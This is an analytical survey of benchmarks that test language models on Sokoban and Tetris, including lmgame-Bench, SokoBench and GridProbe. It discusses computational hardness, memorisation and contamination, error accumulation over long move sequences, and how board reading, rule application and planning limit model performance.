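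No bound of this precise kind seems to exist for Sokoban or Tetris, so the refutation probably didn't invalidate any results about them. Brunner and colleagues list examples including colouring, route-finding and guarding terrain, but no puzzle games. The most closely related problem may be moving many robots to their destinations without collisions. *Refined Hardness of Distance-Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2022) derived running-time bounds for that problem from the exponential-time hypothesis.

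Theorists still have to rely on such assumptions. One way to prove that P differs from NP would be to show that some problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than any polynomial. But *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that nobody has even proved that any problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input.

### What makes a level hard for people

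Petr Jarušek and Radek Pelánek studied the difficulty of individual Sokoban levels in *Difficulty Rating of Sokoban Puzzle* (2010). They collected hundreds of hours of play from people using a web-based version of the game that recorded their moves. They measured difficulty by solving time and compared it with properties that a program can calculate from the level.

The size of the state space and the length of the shortest solution only weakly predicted how long people took to solve a level. Levels that were similar in both respects could take very different amounts of time. Measures based on a level's structure, such as whether the player can divide it into parts and solve them separately, worked better. Jarušek and Pelánek also simulated a player who tended to move towards the goal but partly wandered at random, and the time this simulated player needed was a better predictor of human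 difficulty.

The number of positions is a poor measure of a level's difficulty. The small level shown at the beginning has 12 floor squares, one box and at most 132 positions. Adding an empty side room of 38 squares raises that limit to 2,450, but the solution is still the same four moves. Solution length can be just as misleading, because a long corridor adds many moves but no decisions, while a short solution may require a push that at first seems to take a box away from its target.

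These results are about people, and different levels may be difficult for a language model. For example, a person can see the whole board at once, while a model may make mistakes about where a box is during a long series of moves. Solution length could therefore affect difficulty more for a model than for a person, even when the extra moves involve no decisions.

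## lmgame-Bench and the argument that many positions prevent memorisation

The number of positions is a poor guide to a level's difficulty, but test designers also cite a large number as protection against memorised answers. Hu and colleagues make this argument in *lmgame-Bench*, a suite of six video games released in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### Six games and a harness

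Besides Sokoban and Tetris, the suite contains Candy Crush, 2048, the platform game Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama in which the player questions witnesses and presents evidence. In their conference slides for *lmgame-Bench*, the researchers say they wanted common games that call on different abilities and separate strong models from weak ones. They don't list computational hardness among their reasons, and mention it only when they discuss contamination.

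Hu and colleagues tested 13 models, with and without a harness. Without the harness, a model sees a screenshot and replies with a move. The harness's perception module takes the board from the game's own data and gives the model a list of objects and their coordinates. Its memory module adds the last few positions and moves, along with short notes on what to do better. OpenAI's o3 wrote these notes, so weaker models that used the full harness had some help from one of the strongest. The researchers could also turn reasoning tokens on or off for models that could produce them.

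In Sokoban, the score is the total number of boxes on targets across a series of levels, counted until the first deadlock. In Tetris, a player gets one point for each piece placed and ten for each row cleared, until the game is lost.

### Scores in Sokoban and Tetris

Three of the models can't process images, so they played only with the harness. Most of the scores below are averages of three runs, but o1 and o3 mostly played once because of the cost.

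| Player | Sokoban, no harness | Sokoban, harness | Tetris, no harness | Tetris, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 31.0 | 42.0 |
| o1 | 0 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 35.0 |
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 5.3 | 15.0 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 4.3 | 12.3 | 23.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | – | 5.7 | – | 21.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1.7 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 12.3 | 14.7 |
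| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 1.3 | – | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 13.0 | 13.7 |
| o1-mini | – | 1.3 | – | 11.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 10.3 |
| Random moves | 0 | 0 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

Without the harness, seven of the ten models that could play scored zero in Sokoban, the same as random moves. Across all six games, 60% of runs beat random play without the harness, and 86.7% did with it.

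Most of the improvement in Sokoban came from a better view of the board. In a separate comparison, o4-mini scored 1.3 from screenshots and 5.3 with the perception module, and adding the memory module raised neither score. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 1.0 to 6.0 with perception alone. It scored 4.3 with both modules, but the runs vary too much to draw a conclusion from that drop. The very low scores without the harness therefore reflect trouble with images more than with planning.

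With the harness, all nine models that write reasoning tokens scored above zero in Sokoban, and the four that don't scored zero. The two groups were less clearly separated in Tetris, where DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, which both write reasoning tokens, did about as well as the models that don't.

The Tetris scores make the models' play look better than it was. On a board of the usual width, each cleared row takes at least two and a half pieces and so accounts for at least 12.5 points. o3's 42 points can include at most three cleared rows, while Dellacherie's hand-written formula cleared 660,000 rows per game.

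Later models improved on these scores. On the *lmgame-Bench* leaderboard in December 2025, GPT-5 scored 11 points in Sokoban and 84.3 in Tetris. Grok 4 scored 125.7 in Tetris, which means at most about ten cleared rows, but only 6.3 in Sokoban, less than o3. GPT-5 therefore ranked above Grok 4 in Sokoban and below it in Tetris, although both games have hardness proofs.

### Eight models and twenty other tests

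Hu and colleagues also compared eight of the models' rankings in the games with their rankings on 20 established tests. The Sokoban ranking was similar to the rankings in mathematics and programming. The Tetris ranking was closer to those on word and picture puzzles, such as the New York Times game Connections. The researchers then fitted a formula to predict a model's rank in a game from its ranks in language, physics, vision, mathematics and programming. Mathematics and programming had the largest weights for both Sokoban and Tetris.

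The formula has five weights and a constant, so a close fit to the rankings of only eight models is weak evidence for these weights. When the researchers replaced language and physics with general knowledge and puzzles, the weight of mathematics for Tetris fell from about 2 to almost zero, and the fit improved.

The link between Sokoban and mathematics may simply reflect which models reason at length before they answer. With the harness, the five models that write reasoning tokens took the top five places in Sokoban, and the other three scored zero. Reasoning tokens also help with mathematics and programming.

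### Training on levels with one box

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on Sokoban boards with a single box and 6 by 6 squares, including the outer wall. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so makes similar ones more likely. The model's success rate on a separate set of test levels rose from 11.3% to 24.2%.

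Some of this improvement carried over to other tasks:

| Task | Before training | After Sokoban training |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 by 6 | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Sokoban, 8 by 8 | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| Tetris, 4 by 4, single-square pieces | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| Tetris, 4 by 4, two-square pieces | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| Blocks World, described in words | 64.7% | 64.1% |
| Blocks World, drawn as a grid | 9.0% | 29.5% |
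| Simulated online shopping | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| School mathematics problems | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| Database queries | 25.0% | 17.5% |

The reply format may explain part of the gain in Sokoban. In the results above, the model had to write down its thoughts before choosing its moves. When it could give the moves directly, the untrained model solved 21.1% of the 6-by-6 levels, and the best trained version solved 24.6%. Training may therefore have mainly taught the model to handle a format that had been lowering its score.

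The researchers answer this objection by pointing to the grid version of Blocks World, where the trained model scored 29.5%, well above the untrained model's score in either format (9.0% and 12.8%). This is good evidence that the model learned more than the format, at least for tasks that involve reading a grid.

Each level has at most 16 floor squares inside its outer wall, so it has at most 16 × 15 = 240 positions, yet the trained model failed on three quarters of the levels.

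### Other Tetris experiments in 2026

Other researchers have used Tetris to study how models learn, how well they work with search programs and whether they play better by writing code.

*S³Gym* (2026) tests whether models can learn from their own attempts. Seven models practised Tetris for 30 games on a 10-by-10 board, either keeping the record of their earlier games or writing themselves a summary of the lessons. Each model played three test games before practice and after every three practice games. The test games used an 8-by-8 board, different random pieces and a limit of 64 steps.

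GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 4.2 when it kept the full record and 3.5 when it used summaries. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 2.0 with the record and 1.1 with summaries. GPT-4o averaged 0.03, or one point in 33 games. With the full record, GPT-5.5 scored roughly three points more after it started practising than in its first test. This suggests that it learned tactics that also worked on a smaller board, although luck greatly affects the scores because each test had only three games.

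The researchers also retrained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on its own practice games. After 19 rounds it still had not scored a point in the Tetris tests, possibly because its practice games contained too few successes to learn from.

Song and Zhu (2026), in *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility*, examined whether a language model can improve on an ordinary search program. Their program played on a 10-by-20 board and used beam search, which follows a fixed number of promising lines of play (the beam width) and drops the rest. One of five Qwen models, ranging from 7 billion to about 200 billion parameters, then reworked the program's proposals.

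Increasing the beam width by one added about 1.4 cleared rows for the program alone, but only 0.5 when it was combined with a language model. The largest models did no better than the smallest. The combination almost matched the program alone when the prompt was minimal and required only the answer, but did worse when the prompt required more analysis. These models therefore did the least harm when they left the program's choices mostly unchanged.

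In *I Built TetrisBench, Where LLMs Compete at Playing Tetris*, Li (2026), who works at the venture capital firm a16z, tried two ways of having language models play Tetris. Li first sent models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 the board as structured text and asked for the next move. Li describes the results as terrible, with inconsistent and often self-destructive moves, but gives no scores.

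In the second version, the models instead wrote a scoring function, which they could rewrite during the game. An ordinary program used this function to rate every legal placement and chose the best, much as Dellacherie's program did. The models now beat most human players, although the best players still beat some of the models. In games between models, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest win rate, at 62.0%, and rewrote its function only 1.22 times per game on average.

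The board and the rules were the same in both versions, so their complexity can't explain the difference. To choose each move directly, the model has to judge a new board every time, while to write a scoring function it has to know which features of a board matter. People have been publishing lists of those features for decades.

### The argument about memorisation

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's training data may already contain pictures and scripts from public games. They checked two of the six games for this contamination.

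For Super Mario Bros., the researchers shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level and asked six models to put them back in order. The best model placed about 31% correctly, compared with 9% by chance, and they found no significant link between this skill and a model's ranking. For Ace Attorney, they asked 11 models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations from two published cases. Models that came closer to the real script tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.77.

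The researchers then replaced the names in Ace Attorney, paraphrased the story and told the models to forget what they knew of the game. Among six models, the correlation between recall and score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. A moderate effect of memory could easily remain, because with six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The researchers' claim that the correlation disappeared is therefore too strong.

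lmgame-Bench doesn't check Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 or Candy Crush for memorisation. It argues that their combinatorial state spaces make "overlap with training data negligible". In support, it cites three hardness papers: Dor and Zwick on Sokoban, Demaine and colleagues on Tetris, and Gualà, Leucci and Natale on match-three games. It cites none for 2048.

The full argument is that a hardness proof shows that a game has a vast number of positions, so training data can contain only a tiny fraction of them, and a model is very unlikely to have seen the ones in the test.

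Hardness implies many positions when boards can grow without limit, since otherwise a program could list them all. But the proofs don't establish how many positions a board of a particular size has, and the 6-by-6 training levels have very few. Finding out how many positions a test involves requires counting them.

The decision to check Super Mario Bros. also seems inconsistent with this argument. Erik Demaine, Giovanni Viglietta and Aaron Williams proved in 2016 that a generalised version of the game is PSPACE-complete. Mario, the enemies and the blocks can also be arranged in an enormous number of ways, so by the same reasoning the game should have been exempt too. Checking it still made sense because the opening level is the same for every player.

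### Random pieces and fixed levels

The conclusion is reasonable for Tetris. Even a training set with 100 trillion different boards would contain fewer than one in 10⁴⁶ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible ways to fill the board.

Ordinary play doesn't reach all these boards equally often, and openings are easy to memorise because the first piece can produce only 162 different boards. But the number of possibilities multiplies with every piece, so a player soon reaches boards that nobody has recorded. This assumes that the pieces arrive in a different order each time. If every run used the same sequence, a model could memorise one good game.

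Sokoban has no randomness and each level has a single starting position, so a solution that works once will always work. A model that has memorised the solution does not need to handle positions outside it, however many there are. A 200-move solution takes up only about three lines of text, and fifty would fill around five pages.

Solutions to some well-known Sokoban levels are available online. For example, MiniHack's *Sokoban* environments, which are used to train and test agents, take their levels directly from the computer game NetHack, and MiniHack's documentation links to the solutions on a fan wiki.

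Hu and colleagues don't name the Sokoban levels that their models played, but they write that they deliberately reuse well-known games and try to preserve the original settings. They also add up boxes over successive levels, which suggests a fixed series. According to the *lmgame-Bench* documentation, Sokoban runs from the public code without extra files, so the code must contain either the levels or a program that generates them. If the levels are fixed, they have been public since June 2025 at the latest, and the training data of newer models may include them.

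The 2025 scores give little sign of memorised solutions. A model that could reproduce them would not score zero, and even o3 placed only eight boxes before its first deadlock. A much higher score from a newer model would be harder to interpret. Mirroring each level would be an easy check, because it swaps left and right in the solution but leaves the difficulty unchanged. A model that did much worse on the mirrored levels would probably be recalling solutions to the originals.

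A model can also do well in a position it has never seen because it has learned general tactics. Dellacherie's formula uses only six features and can rate a placement on any Tetris board. In Sokoban, "keep boxes out of corners" applies to many positions. A model may recall such rules as soon as it recognises the game, and some models recognise it even when a test disguises it. Learned tactics are not contamination, because the model still has to apply them, but they may let it handle a new position without much searching.

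### Many positions, fresh levels and hard search

A test might be easy even if nobody could memorise its answers. There are about 10²⁰⁰ ways to choose two 100-digit numbers, far more than there are Tetris boards. No model can have stored all the sums, but anyone who learned addition in primary school can work out any of them.

A test level can therefore have many positions, be fresh, or require a hard search, and it can have any of these properties without the others. A level is fresh if neither it nor its solution was in the model's training data. It requires a hard search if a player has to explore many lines of play because no simple rule leads to the goal.

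| Test | Many positions? | Fresh? | Hard search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks | yes, about 3.5 billion | no, the usual start is always the same | no, a simple rule solves it |
| New 6-by-6 Sokoban level, one box | no, at most 240 | yes | no |
| Well-known Sokoban level, ten boxes | yes | no | often, unless the model recalls the solution |
| New Sokoban level, ten boxes | yes | yes | depends on the level |
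| Ordinary Tetris, random pieces | yes | yes | no, a scoring formula can survive for a long time |

Hu and colleagues infer from the large number of possible positions that a model will face positions it has not seen before. This works for Tetris because the random pieces keep producing new boards, but in Sokoban it depends on where the levels come from.

### Levels made by playing backwards

A program can generate new Sokoban levels. Placing walls, boxes and targets at random often produces a level with no solution, and checking whether a solution exists means solving the level. Generators can avoid this by starting from a solved board and playing backwards.

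A small level in RAGEN's *Sokoban Environment*, part of the documentation for the training software that Hu and colleagues used, can serve as an example. Here it is in the notation used earlier, with the backward game that would produce it:

```
solved     after a pull   after a walk
######     ######         ######
#    #     #    #         #  @ #
# @* #     #@$. #         # $. #
###  #     ###  #         ###  #
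######     ######         ######
```

In backward play, the player pulls boxes instead of pushing them. Here the player steps left, pulling the box off its target, then walks up one square and right two. The board on the right becomes the starting position of the level. To solve it, the player reverses these moves, walking left twice and down once, then pushing the box right (lldR). Every pull is a push in reverse, so the generator gets a solution with each level without searching for one.

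Hu and colleagues took their training levels from a public program of this kind. Olloxan's *gym-sokoban*, a copy of that program, builds rooms at random to give neural networks varied levels to practise on. If a designer generates the test levels after a model's training ends and keeps them private, the model can't have memorised their solutions except by coincidence.

Such coincidences are possible on small boards. A 6-by-6 level with one box has at most about 27.5 million layouts, many of them unsolvable. Some of the others are mirror images or rotations of one another, and so are effectively the same puzzle. A generator may also produce some layouts much more often than others. Using different random numbers for training and testing therefore doesn't guarantee that the test levels are new, so the designer has to compare the two sets directly.

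Generated levels may also no longer be new to a model once they are public. Guez, Mirza and colleagues published *Boxoban*, a large collection of levels for a game modelled on Sokoban. Developers can train new models on such a collection, and copies may end up in training data by accident.

Playing backwards doesn't guarantee a hard level either. The example above needs only one push. A longer backward game may help, but the player might spend most of it walking in circles, or the finished level might have a shortcut. A generator can play many backward games and keep those in which the boxes end up far from their targets, though distance, like solution length, is an imperfect sign of difficulty.

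The method also leaves out much of what makes Sokoban PSPACE-complete. The theorem concerns whether a level can be solved, and levels made this way always can be. Their shortest solutions are never longer than the backward games that produced them, so a generator that runs in polynomial time can't produce levels like Potma's, whose solutions are exponentially long. Finding a solution may still be difficult, but there is always one short enough to check quickly, as with problems in NP.

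## SokoBench and GridProbe: reading the board, tracking moves and searching ahead

A model that fails a Sokoban level may have misread the board, lost track of a box or chosen a bad push, and its success rate doesn't show which. Two tests from 2026 separate these causes. SokoBench, which Monti and colleagues released in January, removes almost all the search from the game. *Lost in the Grid*, by Zhang, Tan and colleagues, introduced GridProbe in November. GridProbe keeps the search but also separately tests reading the board, the rules and tracking.

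### One box in a corridor

Every SokoBench level is a straight corridor one square wide. The player starts at one end, the target is at the other, and a single box stands between them. A short one looks like this:

```
########
#@ $  .#
########
```

The solution is rRRR, one step and three pushes. The player only has to decide when to stop, and can't cause a deadlock. Even a corridor of 100 squares has at most 4,950 positions, because the player can't get past the box.

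Monti and colleagues built corridors 5 to 100 squares long, in steps of five, and rotated each into four orientations, for a total of 80 levels. They ran three reasoning models, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B, eight times on each level. The prompt contained the instructions and one solved example. All three models did well on short corridors, did steadily worse once the solution took more than about 25 moves, and failed completely on the longest corridors.

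SokoBench accepts an answer only if it matches the shortest solution exactly, which is stricter than the game itself. The target lies against the end wall, so an extra push leaves the box in place and the level solved, but SokoBench scores that answer as a failure. Under the ordinary rules, a model could solve every corridor by writing 100 moves in the right direction, without working out the corridor's length. The test therefore mainly measures whether a model can determine that length exactly.

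### Losing count

Monti and colleagues also attribute most of the failures to counting. When they gave partial credit for answers that stopped too early, the scores followed much the same pattern as before. They then calculated where each answer would take the player if nothing blocked its path. Some answers put the player on the target, where the box should be, and the researchers conclude that the models ignored the game's physical rules. But a model that counted one square too many would produce the same result.

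The models didn't give up early, although Shojaee and colleagues had reported that models did so on other puzzles. In correct answers, they wrote roughly 30 to 50 more tokens for each additional square of corridor. On long corridors, they often repeated the same step in their notes until they reached the token limit.

GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well at a length of 50. Monti and colleagues suspect memorisation but can't confirm it. Chance may also have contributed, since each model had only 32 attempts at each length.

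Pushkin and Abbé found a similar weakness in Checker Jumping, where the models mostly chose the right move but then wrote down the wrong board. These mistakes tended to occur in long blocks of same-coloured checkers. In Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, the models updated the board more reliably, and most of their mistakes were in choosing the move. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the squares, but didn't test this.

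### How small errors add up

Monti and colleagues explain the decline by an accumulation of small errors, as in Tower of Hanoi. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the whole answer, the chances of getting each step right multiply. The model then gets all *L* steps right with probability

(1 − *p*)ᴸ

They don't estimate *p*. The table shows what the formula gives for three possible values.

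| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time fails most corridors of 50 squares. If *p* is the error rate per step, success falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*) steps, or about 0.69/*p*. This is 34 steps for an error rate of 2% and 693 for a rate of 0.1%. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets the model manage corridors about ten times as long, so a collapse at one length doesn't show that the limit is permanent.

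The formula fits the corridor results only roughly. With a constant error rate, accuracy would start to fall immediately, but Monti and colleagues describe a plateau followed by a steep drop. This suggests that errors become more frequent as corridors get longer.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the best-known version of this reasoning to Yann LeCun and lists its three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from them. Other experiments have tested these assumptions.

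Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, answering without reasoning tokens, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

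The error rate also rose during the task. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. With an error-free history, the largest models remained almost perfect for 100 turns, while smaller ones still got worse as the text grew longer. Earlier errors did not affect Qwen3 models that wrote reasoning tokens.

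*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to tasks of 5 to 50 steps. The formula explained more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on two of the three tasks: rotating and rearranging a 3-by-3 grid, and updating seven variables. On the variable-updating task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fitted error rate was 1.3% per step. At that rate, the formula predicts 52% success at 50 steps, and the model scored 55%.

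Chapra and colleagues argue that the formula is still too optimistic, because one mistake makes later ones more likely. This argument doesn't work when a single mistake makes the answer wrong, since further mistakes can't lower the score. The formula only requires that the chance of a *first* mistake stays the same from step to step. Sinha and colleagues' finding about the effect of earlier errors therefore can't explain why models fail long corridors, although the effect of longer text could.

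Models can also recover from a mistake or get lucky. In Chapra and colleagues' tests, 14.5% of the correct final answers followed a wrong intermediate step. Miranda points out that if a checker catches errors and lets the model try again, the success rate no longer has to fall exponentially with length.

### A planner that solves the wrong corridor

In a second experiment, Monti and colleagues connected GPT-5-mini to a classical planner, a search program that works from a formal description of a puzzle. A person had already written the rules of Sokoban in the planner's language, so the model only had to describe the particular corridor, and the planner then found the moves. DeepSeek R1 and two other models couldn't use the tools reliably, so the researchers fully tested only GPT-5-mini.

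The planner helped only modestly. Accuracy still fell as corridors got longer, but more slowly. GPT-5-mini made just seven syntax errors in 320 runs. The more common problem was a valid description of a corridor of the wrong size, which the planner then solved correctly. Vertical corridors caused much more trouble than horizontal ones, possibly because each square is on a separate line of text.

The model still failed when the planner did all the planning and tracking, because it misjudged the length of the corridor. This is the best evidence about the cause of the failures. SokoBench therefore isolates a failure that occurs without search, and much of it comes from misreading the board.

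Monti and colleagues drew a broader conclusion in their January 2026 preprint, whose abstract describes "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity" and refers to "inherent architectural limitations". The abstract of the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* contains neither phrase. That abstract attributes the decline to "non-recoverable error accumulation under single-pass autoregressive decoding", meaning that the model writes one token after another and can't go back to correct a mistake. It mentions counting characters and keeping track of long but simple sequences, but not the architecture.

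The published wording fits the results better. An experiment with three models can't establish what an architecture can do, and other models have completed far longer sequences. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps a model could complete in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is easier to organise than following a box, because the numbers can be added in any order, but newer models have also written valid plans of several hundred steps for other puzzles.

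In the published abstract, Monti and colleagues still say that more computation when answering may not be enough to solve the problem. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they kept the GPT models at medium reasoning effort throughout. They also acknowledge that row and column numbers might help, and that results in corridors may not carry over to richer puzzles.

### How GridProbe separates the skills

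GridProbe consists of 225 ordinary small Sokoban levels. Zhang and colleagues generated them by playing backwards, with 25 for each combination of board size (6 by 6, 8 by 8 or 10 by 10) and number of boxes (one, two or three). The reference solutions take 2 to 67 moves (median 19) and 2 to 19 pushes.

Each model saw every level once as an image and once as a text grid with the same information. The text grid used an underscore for empty floor, so every square was a visible character. In one setting, the model gave its whole solution in a single answer. In the other, it made at most three moves per turn and then saw the new board. A solution counted if it used at most three times as many moves as the reference solution.

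Four additional tests, or probes, use boards from the same generator:

- Recognition: the model names the object in a marked square.
- Location: it gives the row and column of a marked square.
- Single move: it predicts the result of one move. The player may walk, hit a wall, push a box, or fail to push one because a wall or another box is behind it.
- Tracking: it gives the player's position after each of 5, 10, 15 or 20 moves.

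The seven models differed enormously in how many levels they solved.

| Model | One answer, text | One answer, image | Turn by turn, text | Turn by turn, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 66.2% | 61.8% | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 82.2% | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 8.9% | 1.3% | 32.4% | 5.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
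| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The last five models are small open models. When given images, four of them did no better than random moves in either setting, apart from a level or two. The probes show that they failed for different reasons.

| Model | Location, text | Location, image | Single move, text | Single move, image | Tracking, text | Tracking, image |
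|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 99.2% | 89.7% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 83.3% | 23.3% | 81.0% | 50.0% | 60.4% | 43.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.6% | 5.8% | 30.0% | 23.7% | 30.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 81.2% | 29.6% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 11.2% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
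| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 4.2% | 0.8% | 20.3% | 19.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Zhang and colleagues assign each model one main bottleneck by checking rules, perception and planning, in that order. They test the rules with the text version of the single-move probe. Three of its five outcomes are blocked moves, and all five are equally common, so a model that never predicts a blocked move can score at most 40%. If a model's score isn't clearly above 40%, its bottleneck is the rules. If it passes, the researchers compare its results from text and images. A model has a perception bottleneck if it does significantly worse from images both in recognising or locating objects and in turn-by-turn play. Any remaining model that fails some levels has a planning bottleneck.

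By these criteria, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are limited by planning, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking by perception, and the other four by the rules.

### Rules that models know but can't apply

When Zhang and colleagues removed the board and stated what the next two squares contained, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct predicted 98.3% of the moves correctly, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct 96.3% and InternVL3.5-8B 89.0%. The label "Rules" is misleading for these three models, because they can predict how boxes behave but can't find the right two squares in a grid, even a text grid. Only MiniCPM-V 4.6, at 22.7%, seems unable to apply the rules.

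On this probe, reasoning tokens may matter more than model size. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, scored 81.0% from text, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but does not reason first, scored 22.0%. A related text-only model, Qwen3-8B, scored 85.7% with reasoning on and 22.3% with it off. However, InternVL3.5-8B also reasoned before answering and scored only 30.0%.

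### Counting rows and columns in an image

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking applied the rules fairly well from text but often misread images. In 78% of the cases where it mispredicted the outcome of a move from an image, it had also given the wrong starting position. Counting was again the underlying problem. Its accuracy in locating squares fell from 40.4% on 6-by-6 boards to 8.8% on 12-by-12 boards, and nearly half of its wrong answers were off by one square.

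Printing row and column numbers along the edges of the image raised the model's location score from 23.3% to 75.4%, and the share of levels it solved turn by turn from 5.8% to 18.7%. This supports the remedy that both Monti and colleagues and Pushkin and Abbé had suggested for text.

A difficult game can hide how poorly a model reads images. In single-answer Sokoban, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored only 7.6 points lower with images than with text, because it solved few levels either way. The gap was 26.6 points in turn-by-turn Sokoban and 37.7 points in a turn-by-turn maze without boxes, where planning is much easier.

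The two strongest models solved about as many levels from images as from text, so misreading the image can't explain their failures. In the *lmgame-Bench* experiments of 2025, by contrast, models did much better when software read the board for them. But GPT-6.1 still depends on clear drawings. On maze boards in flat colours without grid lines, it located 43.3% of the marked squares, compared with 88.8% when the edges had numbers.

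### Training the weakest stage

Zhang and colleagues then tested their diagnosis that poor board reading held Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking back. If they were right, better reading should improve everything that depends on it. They trained only the parts of the model that process images, using 20,000 questions about what a board contains and where. They left the part that reasons about the game unchanged, and the questions involved no moves or plans.

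| Test, from images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 23.3% | 90.8% |
| Single move | 50.0% | 89.3% |
| Tracking | 43.1% | 67.9% |
| Levels solved in one answer | 1.3% | 10.2% |
| Levels solved turn by turn | 5.8% | 20.4% |

The number of levels solved turn by turn rose from 13 to 46 out of 225. Fewer attempts ran out of moves or turns, but the number that ended in a deadlock only fell from 157 to 155. With better reading, the model could reach and push the boxes, but it still pushed many of them into positions that made the level unsolvable. Before training, the model had solved only 32.4% of the levels from text, so better reading alone couldn't be expected to raise its success rate much above that.

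The same kind of training didn't help a model with a different bottleneck. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct learned to locate every square correctly but still predicted single moves at chance level. After further training on single moves, it reached 84.3% on that probe, but its tracking score was only 1.5% and it solved no levels.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking directly on 8,000 levels with solutions from a search program, but this did not improve its play. Its turn-by-turn success rate stayed at about 5% with images and fell from 32.4% to 18.7% with text. After training, the model wrote more moves per turn and ended more levels in a deadlock.

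These results strongly support the perception diagnosis for this model. The new skill carried over to mazes, where single-answer success rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, and to boards with unfamiliar artwork. But it was still narrow, because success from images fell from 49.3% to 17.5% on mazes from another benchmark that were drawn differently.

*Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation* (2026) also finds that models that read a task better don't necessarily plan better. Even when given an exact symbolic description of the task, its untrained model produced a valid plan only 35.2% of the time.

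### Deadlocks and the need to look ahead

The planning diagnosis for GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is less direct, because a model receives it by passing the other checks. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this diagnosis by training either model, but they replayed every solution and labeled how it ended. A search program confirmed each deadlock, and "unfinished" means the moves ran out after at least one push. The table covers single answers to the 225 levels.

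| Model and input | Solved | Deadlock | Unfinished | No box pushed | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1, text | 149 | 22 | 29 | 10 | 15 |
| GPT-6.1, image | 139 | 37 | 34 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, text | 180 | 15 | 23 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, image | 185 | 11 | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, text | 20 | 82 | 71 | 30 | 22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, image | 3 | 46 | 68 | 85 | 23 |

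The labels describe how an attempt ended but not why. When a model gives all its moves in a single answer, it may push a box into a corner because it planned badly or because it lost track of the box. Turn-by-turn play largely rules out losing track, since the model sees the real board after at most three moves. With the board given as text, GPT-6.1 gained 19 points from playing this way, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had tracked positions almost perfectly, gained only 4.

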